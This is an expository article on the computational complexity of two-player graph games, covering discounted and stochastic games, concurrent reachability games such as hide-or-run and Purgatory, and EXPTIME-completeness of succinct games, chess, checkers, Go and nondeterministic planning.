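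The new strategies guarantee these bounds. Take a vertex u where the corrected lower bound is higher than low(u). Since low(u) is at most 2H below mid(u), corr(u) must be greater than −H, so the lower cut-off did not apply. The edge that Reach chooses, or any edge if Avoid owns u, therefore satisfies gain(u→v) + corr(v) ≥ corr(u). Since corr(v) is at most H, expanding the gain shows that the weight of the edge plus β times the corrected lower bound at v is at least the corrected lower bound at u. The bound at u therefore holds if the bound at v does. At vertices where low(u) was already higher, Reach keeps the old edge, and the old bound still holds. The argument for Avoid is the same with the signs reversed.

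The computation below is for the example with β = ½ and starts with both players using their loops. Each pair gives the number for p, then the number for q.

| Round | low | high | W | H | corr | Corrected lower | Corrected upper | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 12, 18 | 18 | 4.5 | −3, −4.5 | −1.5, 0 | 7.5, 9 | Avoid switches to q→p |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 4, 2 | 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 4, 3 | Reach switches to p→q |

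After the second round, low and high are both (4, 2), and the algorithm stops. In the first round the gap had to fall from 18 to 9 or less, and it fell to 4.

The gap must reach zero after polynomially many rounds, although halving alone would not ensure this, since a positive number can be halved forever. Every guarantee is the total along a path and a cycle, so the gap is always a combination of a limited list of numbers with small whole-number coefficients. Lu and colleagues show that all positive gaps of this form lie in polynomially many ranges, and that only polynomially many halvings fit into each. Very large or very small weights move the ranges but do not add any.

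It remains to solve the equations for corr, which is again a fixed-point problem. This time the map need not be a contraction, only nonexpansive, meaning that it never moves two points farther apart. Lu and colleagues adapted a search procedure from OpenAI's algorithm for linear programming, the problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Earlier polynomial methods for linear programming needed more arithmetic operations when the input numbers had more digits, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. OpenAI removed this dependence in November 2026. Its procedure tries vectors of prices, gets a plus or minus for each coordinate, and ends with a vector that meets every demand consistent with those signs. In a fixed-point search, the signs are the directions in which the map moves each coordinate. They are reliable only in the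 coordinates where the point is farthest from the goal, but that is enough for the procedure to work.

To turn an approximate solution into an exact one, Lu and colleagues first replace the input numbers with short whole numbers that give the same outcome in every comparison the algorithm might make. They then use linear programming to find the exact solution for the short numbers and transfer it back to the original ones.

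The last step is to choose β so close to 1 that optimal strategies for the discounted game are also optimal for the mean payoff, which solves deterministic mean-payoff games in polynomial time. The paper does not discuss parity games, but the reduction with weights (−n)^p applies directly. The priorities of a parity game can be renumbered so that none exceeds n + 1, and the weights then have at most about n·log n digits. The algorithm's number of operations does not depend on the size of the weights, so parity games are also in P.

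The algorithm is useless in practice so far. The bound on the number of price vectors grows like the sixtieth power of the number of vertices. For an arena of seven vertices, the procedure as written would try more than 10^74 price vectors, although each player in the seven-vertex example has only eight memoryless strategies.

### Removing chance vertices one at a time

Lu and colleagues extend the algorithm to arenas with k chance vertices. They remove the edges of one chance vertex c and treat the game as ending there with an unknown value x. For each x, the resulting game has one fewer chance vertex. Solving it gives values for the successors of c, whose average, weighted by the probabilities at c, should equal x. Let g(x) be this average minus x. In the arena with a coin toss at d and a loop at f, the successors a and f have values 1 and 0 whatever x is, so g(x) = ½ − x, and the value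 of d is ½. Without the loop, f has value x, because Reach can always bring the token back to d. Then g(x) = ½ + ½x − x, which is zero at x = 1.

Discounting makes g strictly decreasing, so it has exactly one zero. To find it exactly rather than approximate it by bisection, the algorithm runs the solver for k − 1 chance vertices with x as an unknown. Every quantity that depends on the weights then has the form ax + b. When the solver has to test whether ax + b is positive, the algorithm solves the smaller game once with x = −b/a. The sign of g there shows whether the zero is above or below −b/a.

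Each comparison in one run of the smaller solver can thus require another full run. The time for k chance vertices is roughly the square of the time for k − 1, so the total is N^(O(2^k)) operations, where N measures the size of the arena. This is polynomial for fixed k, but ten chance vertices multiply the exponent by about a thousand.

Much faster algorithms already existed for plain reachability when the number k of chance vertices is small. Hugo Gimbert and Florian Horn observed in 2009 that knowing the order of the chance vertices by value is enough to solve the game. Reach forces the token to the target if possible, otherwise to the best chance vertex it can force, and so on, which takes one attractor computation per chance vertex. Trying all orders takes k! rounds. Rasmus Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen later gave a bound proportional to k·2^k·(k·log k + n) for fair coins, which is about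 ten million for ten coins and a thousand vertices. The result of Lu and colleagues is more general because it covers arbitrary weights and probabilities, whereas earlier algorithms for mean-payoff games with a few chance vertices took time that grew with the size of the weights.

### Any number of coin tosses

The doubling exponent comes from requiring an exact method whose running time doesn't depend on the size of the numbers. If the running time may grow with the number of digits, a shorter argument works for simple stochastic games with any number of chance vertices. It combines a lemma of Lu and colleagues with an implication that Soleymani and Farina state.

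The lemma applies to any nonexpansive map on a cube. It is not specific to games, so it sets no limit on chance vertices. It gives an algorithm that finds a point the map moves by at most 2^(−q), in time polynomial in q and the dimension. The proof also covers contractions with factor 1 − 2^(−b), for which the algorithm finds a point within 2^(−q) of the fixed point in time polynomial in q, b and the dimension. Soleymani and Farina had noted in October that an algorithm of this kind would settle the complexity of simple stochastic games.

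Suppose the game stops at every move with a tiny probability 2^(−b). The values are then the fixed point of a contraction with one coordinate per vertex, which takes maximums at Reach's vertices, minimums at Avoid's and weighted averages at chance vertices. A b polynomial in the length of the input is enough to make the effect of stopping on the values negligible. The true values are fractions with polynomially many digits, so a sufficiently close approximation determines them exactly. This puts simple stochastic games in P, and the equivalence proved by Andersson and Miltersen extends the result to parity, mean-payoff and discounted games with chance vertices.

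Lu and colleagues state their theorem only for a fixed number of chance vertices. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, Kalai (2026) lists, among that month's advances connected with linear programming, a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the optimal strategy in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, with no limit on the number of chance vertices.

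## What changes when both players move at the same time?

In every game so far, one player moves at a time, and the other sees the move before replying. This order decided the winner in the robot example, where the robot could always deliver the parcel if it saw the door first, but not if it had to commit first. In a concurrent reachability game, Reach and Avoid each choose a move at every vertex without seeing the other's choice, and the two moves together determine the next vertex. The players still see every vertex the token visits. Games that hide the state are a separate and harder problem. A turn-based game is the special case in which, at every vertex, one of the players has only one move.

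*Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) illustrates the difference with a snowball fight. Reach throws a snowball at the left or right window, and Avoid stands behind one of them. If they pick the same window, the snowball hits Avoid and Reach wins. Otherwise they play another round.

If Reach uses a strategy without randomness, Avoid can predict every throw and stand behind the other window. Avoid has no winning strategy without randomness either, because Reach could predict where Avoid will stand. So determinacy fails. The earlier proof relied on Avoid having, at each of its vertices outside the attractor, a move that stays outside. Here the throwing vertex is outside the target's attractor, but neither window guarantees that the token stays outside.

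A randomised strategy assigns a probability to each available move. Avoid may know these probabilities, but not which move Reach will make next. If Reach tosses a fair coin before each throw to pick the window, the throw hits with probability ½ wherever Avoid stands. The probability of ten misses in a row is 1/1,024, and the probability of missing forever is zero.

### Hide-or-run

Once strategies are random, "Reach can win from this vertex" can mean three different things:

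- Reach wins surely if some strategy makes every possible play reach the target.
- Reach wins almost surely if some strategy reaches the target with probability 1.
- Reach wins limit-surely if, for every ε > 0, some strategy reaches the target with probability at least 1 − ε. The strategy may depend on ε.

The value of a vertex is the highest probability of winning that Reach can guarantee, or get arbitrarily close to guaranteeing. Hugh Everett proved in 1957 that Avoid can hold Reach's probability of winning down to this value, or arbitrarily close to it, so randomisation restores a weaker form of determinacy. Reach wins limit-surely when the value is 1. Sure, almost-sure and limit-sure winning coincide in turn-based games without chance, and the last two also coincide in turn-based games with chance. Reach wins the window game almost surely but not surely.

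The last two notions differ in the game hide-or-run, where Reach is hiding behind a small hill and wants to get home, and Avoid has a single snowball.

| | Avoid waits | Avoid throws |
|---|---|---|
| Reach hides | hill (another round) | clear (the snowball is gone, and Reach walks home) |
| Reach runs | home | wet (Reach has lost) |

Suppose Reach runs with probability ε in each round. If Avoid waits forever, Reach eventually runs and gets home. If Avoid throws in round k, Reach loses only by hiding in the first k − 1 rounds and running in round k, which has probability (1 − ε)^(k−1)·ε. This is at most ε, so Reach wins with probability at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, Reach wins with probability at least 0.99 and needs 100 rounds on average if Avoid keeps waiting.

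Reach has no strategy that wins with probability 1. If Reach never runs while Avoid waits, Avoid can wait forever and the game never ends. Otherwise there is a first round in which Reach runs with some probability p > 0, and Avoid wins with probability p by waiting until that round and then throwing.

The robot is in the same situation if it and the door move simultaneously. It can go with probability ε² if the door was open at the last step, with probability ε if the door has been closed for one step, and with certainty if it has been closed for two. With ε = 0.01, the robot delivers the parcel with probability at least 0.989, but any strategy that rules out a collision risks waiting forever.

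### Three polynomial-time algorithms

De Alfaro and his coauthors gave algorithms for all three notions. The input lists the result of every pair of moves at every vertex, and running times are measured in the length of this list. Chance may also affect the next vertex, but only the set of possible outcomes matters here, not their exact probabilities.

The attractor algorithm still decides sure winning in linear time, with one change. It adds a vertex when Reach has a single move that leads into the attractor against every move of Avoid.

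The algorithm for almost-sure winning keeps a set U of candidate vertices, which at first contains every vertex, and repeats three steps:

1. At each vertex in U, find Reach's safe moves, which keep the token in U whatever Avoid does.
2. Find the largest set C of non-target vertices in U where Avoid can hold the token as long as Reach uses only safe moves. At each vertex in C, Avoid must have one move that keeps the token in C against every safe move.
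3. If C is empty, stop. Otherwise delete C from U, along with every vertex from which Reach cannot be certain of staying out of C.

In hide-or-run, C = {wet} in the first round, which leaves U = {hill, clear, home}. Running is now unsafe because it might lead to wet, so in the second round Avoid can hold the token at the hill by waiting, and C = {hill}. The third round deletes nothing, and the algorithm returns {clear, home}. In the window game, both throws are safe and neither window protects Avoid against both, so C is empty in the first round.

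This is a nested fixed point, because step 2 also works by repeated deletion. It starts with all non-target vertices in U and repeatedly removes those where Avoid has no suitable move. The outer loop has to rerun step 2 whenever U shrinks, because Reach loses safe moves and Avoid may gain new places to hold the token. Each round takes linear time and every round but the last deletes a vertex, so the total time is quadratic. The algorithm resembles the one for Büchi games, and de Alfaro and colleagues cite a proof that almost-sure winning reduces to a turn-based Büchi game.

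From the remaining vertices, Reach wins by choosing among the safe moves with equal probability. The token never leaves U, and since Avoid cannot keep it from the target, the probability of reaching the target within n rounds is at least some fixed q > 0. The probability of missing the target in k such stretches is at most (1 − q)^k, which tends to zero as k grows. At a vertex in C, safe moves may leave the token in C forever, and any other move may take it out of U.

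For limit-sure winning, Reach may take a small risk of leaving U if the chance of leaving C is far larger. The algorithm tests whether Reach can make the ratio of these two probabilities as large as desired, by labelling the moves at a vertex:

- A Reach move that cannot lead out of U gets label 0.
- An Avoid move gets the smallest label among the Reach moves that can leave C against it.
- Any other Reach move gets a label once every Avoid move that makes it dangerous has one. Its label is one more than the largest of theirs.

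If every Avoid move gets a label, Reach can escape by playing each move of label i ≥ 1 with probability εⁱ and splitting the remaining probability among the moves of label 0. Against an Avoid move with label i, the probability of leaving C is then at least of order εⁱ, and the probability of leaving U is at most of order εⁱ⁺¹.

At the hill, with U = {hill, clear, home} and C = {hill}, hiding gets label 0. Throwing also gets label 0, since a throw at a hidden Reach leads to clear. Running is dangerous only against a throw, so it gets label 1, and then waiting gets label 1 too. All of Avoid's moves have labels, so the hill stays in U, and the labels reproduce the strategy of running with probability ε. With careful bookkeeping, this algorithm also takes quadratic time.

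| | Sure | Almost sure | Limit-sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | linear | quadratic | quadratic |
| Strategy Reach needs | memoryless, not random | memoryless, random | memoryless, random, one for each ε |
| Strategy Avoid needs to prevent it | memoryless, random | random, counts the rounds | memoryless, random |

Avoid has to count rounds in hide-or-run. With finite memory, Avoid's pattern of throwing would eventually repeat, and Reach could hide whenever a throw was possible and run whenever it was not. Avoid can instead throw with a probability that is always positive but shrinks so quickly that, with probability at least ½, Avoid never throws. Reach may then wait forever if it never runs, and may be hit if it does.

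### Exact values

All three algorithms ask only whether the value is 1. Other values can be awkward numbers. Suppose that when Reach hides and Avoid waits, the game continues with probability r and otherwise Reach loses. Let v be the value at the hill and p the probability that Reach runs. Reach wins with probability 1 − p if Avoid throws, and p + (1 − p)·r·v if Avoid waits. The best p makes the two equal, so v = 1 − p and

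```
r·v² − 2v + 1 = 0,   which gives   v = (1 − √(1 − r)) / r
```

The value is 1 when r = 1, as before, but 2 − √2 (about 0.586) when r = ½. An algorithm cannot output this irrational number as a fraction, so the exact problem is to decide whether the value is at least a given fraction.

This already contains the square-root sum problem, a long-standing open problem that asks, given whole numbers a₁, …, aₖ and K, whether S = √a₁ + … + √aₖ is at most K. Choose a whole number N whose square exceeds every aᵢ, and make k copies of the game, with rᵢ = 1 − aᵢ/N² in copy i. The value vᵢ of copy i then satisfies rᵢ·vᵢ = 1 − √aᵢ/N. Let R be the sum of the rᵢ, and start at a chance vertex that moves to copy i with probability rᵢ/R. The value of this vertex is (k − S/N)/R, so S ≤ K exactly when the value is at least (k − K/N)/R.

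Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis proved this hardness in 2008. Each root is easy to approximate, but nobody has proved that polynomially many digits are enough to tell S from K. Elder (2026) reports in *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility* that the problem was still open on 25 November 2026. That month's algorithm for linear programming does not settle it, because a linear constraint x ≥ √a would need the root itself as an input.

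*The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) strengthened the lower bound in November with a reduction from PosSLP, which asks whether a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications starting from 0 and 1 ends in a positive number. Repeated squaring can make this number exponentially long, so writing it out can take exponential time. The reduction represents a number x between −1 and 1 by a vertex with value (1 + x)/2. It multiplies x and y with a vertex at which both players randomise and whose value is ½ + xy/16. It represents larger numbers as ratios of two numbers in this range. PosSLP-hardness holds even if each player has two moves, transitions are deterministic, and every play ends.

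Asadi and Chatterjee also improved the upper bound by showing that the exact value problem and its complement are both in ∃ℝ. This class contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, and it lies between NP and PSPACE. They express both "the value is at least α" and "the value is below α" as such systems, where the unknowns are the probabilities in one player's strategy and a bound on the value of each vertex. *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (Meiburg, 2026), a paper written almost entirely by ChatGPT, gives a proof that ∃ℝ lies in the counting hierarchy, and OpenAI released a similar proof in October. According to Meiburg, the most essential arguments appear correct, and a group of researchers is still working through the proof. The first level of the counting hierarchy above P contains the problems of deciding whether more than half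 of all possible certificates are valid, and each higher level also allows queries to the level below. The whole hierarchy lies inside PSPACE. If either proof is correct, the exact value problem is in the counting hierarchy too, as Asadi and Chatterjee point out.

### Probabilities too small to write down

Approximating the value avoids comparing it with a threshold, but brings a different difficulty. Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen pose it as a riddle in *Winning concurrent reachability games requires doubly-exponential patience*. Purgatory has seven terraces, and Dante starts on the first. Every day Lucifer hides a penny and Dante guesses which side is up. A correct guess takes him up one terrace, or into Paradise from the seventh. If he wrongly guesses "heads", he goes back to the first terrace, and if he wrongly guesses "tails", he loses the game.

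The value of every terrace is 1, and Dante should nearly always guess heads. Let pᵢ be the probability that Dante guesses tails on terrace i, and ε the acceptable probability of losing. If Lucifer hides heads on terrace 7, Dante loses there with probability p₇, so p₇ can be at most about ε. If Lucifer hides heads up to terrace 6 and tails on terrace 7, Dante loses each climb with probability at least p₆ and succeeds with probability at most p₇, so p₆ can be at most about ε·p₇ = ε². If Lucifer switches to tails after terrace 5, a successful climb needs two correct guesses of tails, so p₅ can be at most about ε·p₆·p₇ = ε⁴. The exponent doubles with each terrace further down and is 64 on terrace 1.

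Hansen and colleagues prove that, to have a ¾ chance of reaching Paradise, Dante must at some point choose a move with a positive probability of at most 12^(−32), about 3·10^(−35), even if his strategy adapts to Lucifer's earlier choices. Lucifer can then keep Dante in Purgatory for an expected 2·10²⁵ years, about 10¹⁵ times the age of the universe.

With forty terraces and ε = ¼, the smallest probability in such a strategy has about a trillion binary digits. Any algorithm that writes out near-optimal strategies as ordinary fractions therefore needs exponential space. The limit-sure algorithm avoids this because its labels record only the powers of ε. Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen (2017), in *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Safety Games*, show that doubly exponentially small probabilities are the worst case for both players. Even a game with only one vertex from which play continues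 can require probabilities exponentially small in the number of moves.

Solving the game for one round, then two, and so on also takes too long. In hide-or-run, counting clear as a win, Reach's best chance of winning within k rounds is k/(k + 1), so it takes 99 rounds to get within 0.01 of the true value, which is 1. *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration* (2010) shows that both this method and repeatedly improving a strategy can take doubly exponentially many steps.

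In 2004 researchers claimed that deciding whether the value lies clearly above or clearly below a threshold is in both NP and coNP for a fixed error. The proof was wrong, and the game Purgatory shows why guessing a strategy as a list of fractions cannot fix it. In 2013 Søren Frederiksen and Peter Bro Miltersen found a shorter notation for the strategies, but checking them still required answers to NP problems. Asadi and Chatterjee removed this requirement, even for errors given in binary.

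One can write numbers as sums of signed powers of two with the exponents in binary. The number ½ − 2^(−2ⁿ) takes about n bits in this form and about 2ⁿ bits as an ordinary binary fraction. Discounting the game slightly makes its values the only solution of their equations. A certificate consists of a strategy for each player, and lower and upper bounds on the values that result when that strategy is fixed. To check the lower bounds, an algorithm substitutes them into the right-hand side of the equations and verifies that none of them exceeds the result. For the upper bounds, it verifies that none of them is below the result.

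The hard part is showing that short bounds exist. Rounding each value separately fails because two values may be so close that they round to the same number when the inequality requires a difference. Asadi and Chatterjee instead sort the values, shrink each gap between neighbours by a factor slightly below 1, and round the gaps. The factors increase from the lowest gap to the highest, which makes the bound a convex function of the true value. The bound at an average is therefore at most the average of the bounds, which gives the inequality the algorithm checks.

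Approximating the value of a concurrent game is therefore in TFNP, the class of search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Whether it is in P is open. The fixed-point search by Lu and colleagues that puts turn-based games with chance in P takes time polynomial in the number of digits of 1 − β, where β is the discount factor. Concurrent games may need a 1 − β as small as 2^(−2ᵇ), where b is polynomial in the length of the input. That number has exponentially many digits, so the bound on the search's running time becomes exponential.

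## Why does a compact description make the problem EXPTIME-complete?

The running times so far are for games given as a list of every vertex and edge, but an engineer describes a large machine by its parts and the rules for changing them. The attractor algorithm still solves a game described this way, but it takes time exponential in the length of the description, and no algorithm solves every such game in polynomial time.

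### An arena written as rules

The vertices of a succinct arena are the 2^n assignments to n Boolean variables, one of which can record whose turn it is. A formula over the variables defines the target set. The edges can come from a formula or circuit Move(x, x′) that is true exactly when an edge leads from assignment x to assignment x′, or from a list of actions, as in AI planning. Each action has a precondition, which must hold before a player can take it, and an effect, which sets some of the variables.

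Suppose the robot from the earlier example now works in a warehouse with 16 rooms and 20 doors between them, and the environment may open or close one door after each robot move. Four variables record the room, twenty record the doors, and one records the turn. Each door needs one action for the environment and two for the robot, such as "if the robot is in room 3 and door 7 is open, put it in room 4". Each player also has an action for waiting, so 62 actions describe an arena of 2^25, or about 34 million, vertices. Another door adds three actions and doubles the number of vertices.

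If a player can set many variables in one move, a vertex may have exponentially many outgoing edges. *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) gives a standard way to avoid this, in which the player sets the variables one at a time, so each move needs only two options.

### Writing the arena out

We can solve a succinct game by listing all the assignments, evaluating the rules to find the edges, and running the attractor algorithm. Evaluating a rule takes polynomial time, and there are 2^n · 2^n pairs of vertices to test, so the total time is exponential in the length of the description, which puts the problem in EXPTIME.

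Twenty Boolean variables give 1,048,576 vertices, which a computer can search easily. Sixty give about 1.15 × 10^18, and a computer that handles a billion vertices per second would need about 36 years to visit each one once. Storing one bit per vertex would take 144 petabytes.

Testing strategies one by one would take far longer than running the attractor algorithm. In an example from *Fundamentals of Computing* with five-bit positions, there are 2^320 pairs of strategies to play against each other, while the algorithm inspects at most 1,024 edges.

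Some solvers work directly on the rules, storing sets of vertices as formulas instead of listing the vertices. They often take less than exponential time, but the lower bound shows that they cannot do so on every input.

### Turing machines with two players

The proof uses Turing machines. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding a symbol, and a head positioned on one cell. It is always in one of a fixed, finite set of states. At each step, the current state and the symbol under the head determine, according to a table of rules, which symbol to write, whether the head moves left or right, and which state comes next. The state, head position and tape contents together are called a configuration, and they determine everything that happens next.

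*Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) defines a Turing machine that can have a choice of next steps and whose states are each labelled existential, universal, accepting or rejecting. An existential configuration leads to acceptance if at least one of its successors does, and a universal one if all of them do. The same two rules determine which vertices join an attractor. An alternating Turing machine therefore accepts its input exactly when Reach wins a reachability game on its configurations, where Reach owns the existential ones, Avoid owns the universal ones, and the accepting ones are the target.

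Some branches of the computation may never end, so Chandra and colleagues define acceptance as a least fixed point. All configurations start undecided. A universal configuration becomes rejecting as soon as one successor is rejecting, even if the computation from another successor runs forever. Some configurations may still be undecided at the fixed point, because neither player can force the computation to halt in its favor. The machine does not accept from these, just as Reach does not win a play that goes on forever.

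### Checking an exponentially long computation

Chandra and colleagues proved that the problems an alternating machine can solve with polynomially many tape cells are exactly the problems in EXPTIME. One direction uses the same argument as the upper bound. A machine with polynomially many cells has exponentially many configurations, so an ordinary machine can list and label them all in exponential time.

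The other direction is more surprising, because a machine that runs for exponentially many steps may write on exponentially many cells, and an alternating machine with only polynomially many cells cannot store even one of that machine's configurations. Instead, Reach makes a claim about a single cell, and Avoid challenges that claim.

Let D be a deterministic Turing machine. We can write its run as a table with one row per step and one column per cell, where each entry gives the cell's symbol and, if the head is there, the state. The game uses the fact that each entry depends only on three entries in the row above, the one directly above it and the two on either side of that one. This holds because the head moves at most one cell per step.

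1. Reach names a step and a cell, and claims that D is in its accepting state there.
2. Reach names three entries in the previous row that would produce the claimed entry under D's rules.
3. Avoid picks one of the three, which becomes the new claim, and play returns to step 2. When the claim is about row 0, the rules of the game compare it with the input.

For example, let D add 1 to a binary number whose lowest digit is on the left. If the head reads 1, D writes 0 and moves right. If it reads 0, D writes 1 and accepts. If it reads a blank, the number has overflowed and D rejects. On the input 111, the run is:

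| Step | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, head | 1 | 1 | blank |
| 1 | 0 | 1, head | 1 | blank |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1, head | blank |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | blank, head |

D rejects, but suppose Reach claims that D accepts in cell 3 at step 3. D accepts only on reading 0, so Reach must say that cell 3 held "0, head" at step 2. That is false, and Avoid picks it. The head can only have come from cell 2, so Reach must say that cell 3 held a 0 at step 1. That is also false, and Avoid picks it. Reach must then say that cell 3 held either a plain 0 or the head at step 0, but the input has neither there, so Avoid wins.

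The argument is the same for every machine. If a claim is false, at least one of the three entries that Reach names is false, because three true entries would produce the true one. Avoid can therefore keep the claim false all the way down to row 0. If the original claim is true, Reach wins by always naming the true entries. (Neither player has to work out the run quickly, since the game asks only whether a winning strategy exists.)

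A position in the game consists of the step number, the cell number, the current claim and the three entries that Reach names. If D has 16 states and 4 symbols, an entry takes 7 bits. For a run of 2^60 steps, a position fits into about 150 bits, although writing out the run would take more than 10^18 rows. Chandra and colleagues use four entries instead of three because they give the state a cell of its own. *Fundamentals of Computing* presents the same proof as a board game called the Halting Game.

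### From the machine to the arena

The remaining step is to write an alternating machine's configurations as assignments to Boolean variables. Suppose the machine has 100 tape cells, 4 symbols and 16 states. Each cell takes two variables, the head's position takes seven and the state takes four, which makes 211 variables. The arena then has about 3 × 10^63 vertices.

Each of the 6,400 combinations of state, symbol and head position has its own set of actions. A typical action is "if the state is 5, the head is on cell 7 and cell 7 holds a 1, then write 0 there, put the head on cell 8 and go to state 9". Reach chooses the action in existential states, and Avoid chooses it in universal states. The target is the set of assignments whose state is accepting. When the machine rejects, the token stays where it is forever. The initial assignment contains the input.

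Reach wins this game exactly when the machine accepts. The number of variables and actions is polynomial in the number of cells, so the construction takes polynomial time. Every problem in EXPTIME can be decided by an alternating machine with polynomially many cells, so it reduces to a succinct reachability game. The succinct game is therefore EXPTIME-complete, and by the time hierarchy theorem it has no polynomial-time algorithm.

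The strength of the lower bound depends on how much the reduction lengthens the input. If a reduction turns an input of length n into a description of length N = n³, it proves only that the time must grow roughly like 2^(N^(1/3)). The Halting Game's board is only a few times longer than the input, and *Fundamentals of Computing* concludes that solving the game takes time exponential in the length of the board.

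### What an opponent adds

The theorem of Chandra and colleagues states that, for any amount of memory S of at least log n, an alternating machine with memory S can solve what an ordinary machine can solve in time c^S, for some constant c. This explains why explicit games are polynomial and succinct games are not. In an explicit arena, a position is a vertex number, which takes log n bits, and c^(log n) is a polynomial in n. In a succinct arena, a position takes n bits, and c^n is exponential.

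| Memory for one position | No opponent | With an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| logarithmic | logarithmic space (a path in an explicit graph) | P (an explicit game) |
| polynomial | PSPACE (a path in a succinct graph) | EXPTIME (a succinct game) |
| exponential | EXPSPACE | 2EXPTIME |

The path problems in the table allow a choice at each step, so their logarithmic-space class is NL, from the section on generalised reachability. Finding a path is NL-complete if the graph is explicit and PSPACE-complete if it is succinct (*The complexity gap in the static analysis of cache accesses*, 2022). Storing a position can take exponential memory in games where a player cannot see the whole state.

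Moving down a column of the table replaces an explicit graph with a succinct description, and the standard complete problems for NL, P and NP become complete for PSPACE, EXPTIME and NEXPTIME respectively. For games, the earlier proof of P-completeness explains why. It turned a circuit into an arena where Reach moves at the OR gates and Avoid moves at the AND gates. The checking game does the same for an exponentially large circuit. Reach's choice of three entries is an OR gate, Avoid's choice among them is an AND gate, and a short list of rules describes all the gates because they repeat the same local pattern.

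Alternating machines are still a standard starting point for hardness proofs about games. *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations* (2026) uses an alternating machine with linear memory to prove that it is EXPTIME-hard to decide whether certain two-player games have a subgame perfect equilibrium that meets given constraints. The arena in that proof is polynomially large, so EXPTIME-hardness does not require a compact description of the arena.

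### Formula games

Larry Stockmeyer and Ashok Chandra proved in 1979 that six games played with logical formulas, G1 to G6, are EXPTIME-complete. In G4, each player owns some Boolean variables with given initial values. On each turn, a player flips one of their own variables or passes. The formula is an OR of clauses, each an AND of variables or their negations. The first player to make the formula true wins.

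The game Peek is a physical version of this. A box contains parallel plates with holes in them, and each player can slide their own plates in or out, one per turn. A player wins by lining up a hole in every plate, which opens a line of sight through the box. Each plate represents a variable, and each possible line of sight represents a clause. A plate blocks a line of sight if its variable has the wrong value for that clause. *Playing Games with Algorithms* (Demaine, 2012) describes Peek and many of the board games below.

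*Complexity of Unbounded Boolean Formula Games* (Chung, 2026) classifies variants of these games and shows that small rule changes can make them much easier to solve. Suppose each player may flip any number of their own variables per turn and wins by making their own formula true. If the first player cannot win immediately, their best move is to set their variables so that the opponent cannot win immediately either. Both players can then pass forever, so the game is decided within the first two turns. Deciding whether the first player can at least draw is therefore in Σ₂ᴾ, a class of problems with one "there exists" followed by one "for all", which lies inside PSPACE.

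In G1, a player loses by making their own formula true, and the game is still EXPTIME-complete. Passing is no longer safe, because the opponent may have changed variables that appear in the player's formula.

Clause length also matters. Stockmeyer and Chandra's proof for G4 used clauses of about a dozen variables, and Chung's proof uses clauses of six. With two variables per clause, the game is in P, because after the first few turns it becomes a race in which an algorithm can count how many flips each player still needs. These results don't cover clauses of three to five variables.

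Chung also reduces alternating machines directly to a formula game, the latch game, in which Player II owns only one variable. Player I's variables hold successive configurations of the machine, and Player I loses by writing a configuration that does not follow from the previous one. Each turn covers two steps of the machine. Player II uses the single variable to pick the successor at the universal step, and Player I picks it at the existential step. If the machine halts, Player I has no legal configuration to write and loses. If play goes on forever, Player I wins. Player I therefore has Avoid's role, and the game is EXPTIME-complete even though Reach makes only one binary choice per turn.

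### Chess, checkers and Go

Standard chess has a fixed board and finitely many positions, so in theory a computer can solve it in constant time by searching them all. Complexity theory applies only when the board size can grow. On an n × n board, the rules stay the same and a position takes about n² entries to describe, so the board is a succinct arena. A square can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in two colours, which makes 13 possible contents and up to 13^64, or about 2 × 10^71, arrangements on the ordinary board.

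Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins an arbitrary position of n × n chess is EXPTIME-complete. Their proof gives each side one king and numbers of pawns, bishops, rooks and queens that grow with the board, and it needs no knights. The theorem leaves out the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after a long stretch without captures or pawn moves. Because it covers arbitrary positions, it also doesn't establish how hard it is to play well from the usual starting position.

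J. M. Robson proved that n × n checkers is EXPTIME-complete, again for arbitrary positions. According to Demaine, it is an open question who wins from a natural starting position on a large board. But Jonathan Schaeffer and coauthors computed in 2007 that ordinary 8 × 8 checkers is a draw.

Robson also proved that Go is EXPTIME-complete under the Japanese rules. A ko is a position in Go where a player can capture a stone and the opponent could then capture back, restoring the previous board. The ko rule forbids this immediate recapture, so the opponent has to move elsewhere first. Robson's construction depends on the ko fights that result. An earlier proof by Lichtenstein and Michael Sipser, which did not use ko fights, showed only that Go is PSPACE-hard.

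Even a game with very simple rules can take exponential time to solve. In Linear Chess, from *Fundamentals of Computing*, the pieces fill a single row, with all "weak" pieces to the left of all "shy" ones. Only the two pieces at the border fight. If they have the same gender, the weak piece loses, and otherwise the shy one does. The winning side replaces the losing piece with one of its own, chosen from a table of allowed replacements. The game simulates the Halting Game and therefore takes exponential time to solve.

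A small graph can also describe a large arena if the game has several tokens. In the pursuit game Cops and Robbers, k cops and a robber move along the edges of an explicit graph, and the cops win if one of them lands on the robber. With one cop and 100 vertices, there are 10,000 ways to place the two tokens, and the attractor algorithm solves the game quickly. With ten cops, there are 10^22 ways to place the tokens. The game can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed k, but many versions are EXPTIME-complete when k is part of the input.

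### Planning when actions can go wrong

In AI planning, an agent looks for a way to reach a goal from a given initial state. Boolean variables describe the state, and actions change it. If every action has only one possible effect, the problem is to find a path in a succinct graph, which is PSPACE-complete. In non-deterministic planning, an action may have several possible effects, and the agent does not control which one occurs. This corresponds to a game in which the agent plays Reach and Avoid chooses the effect of each action.

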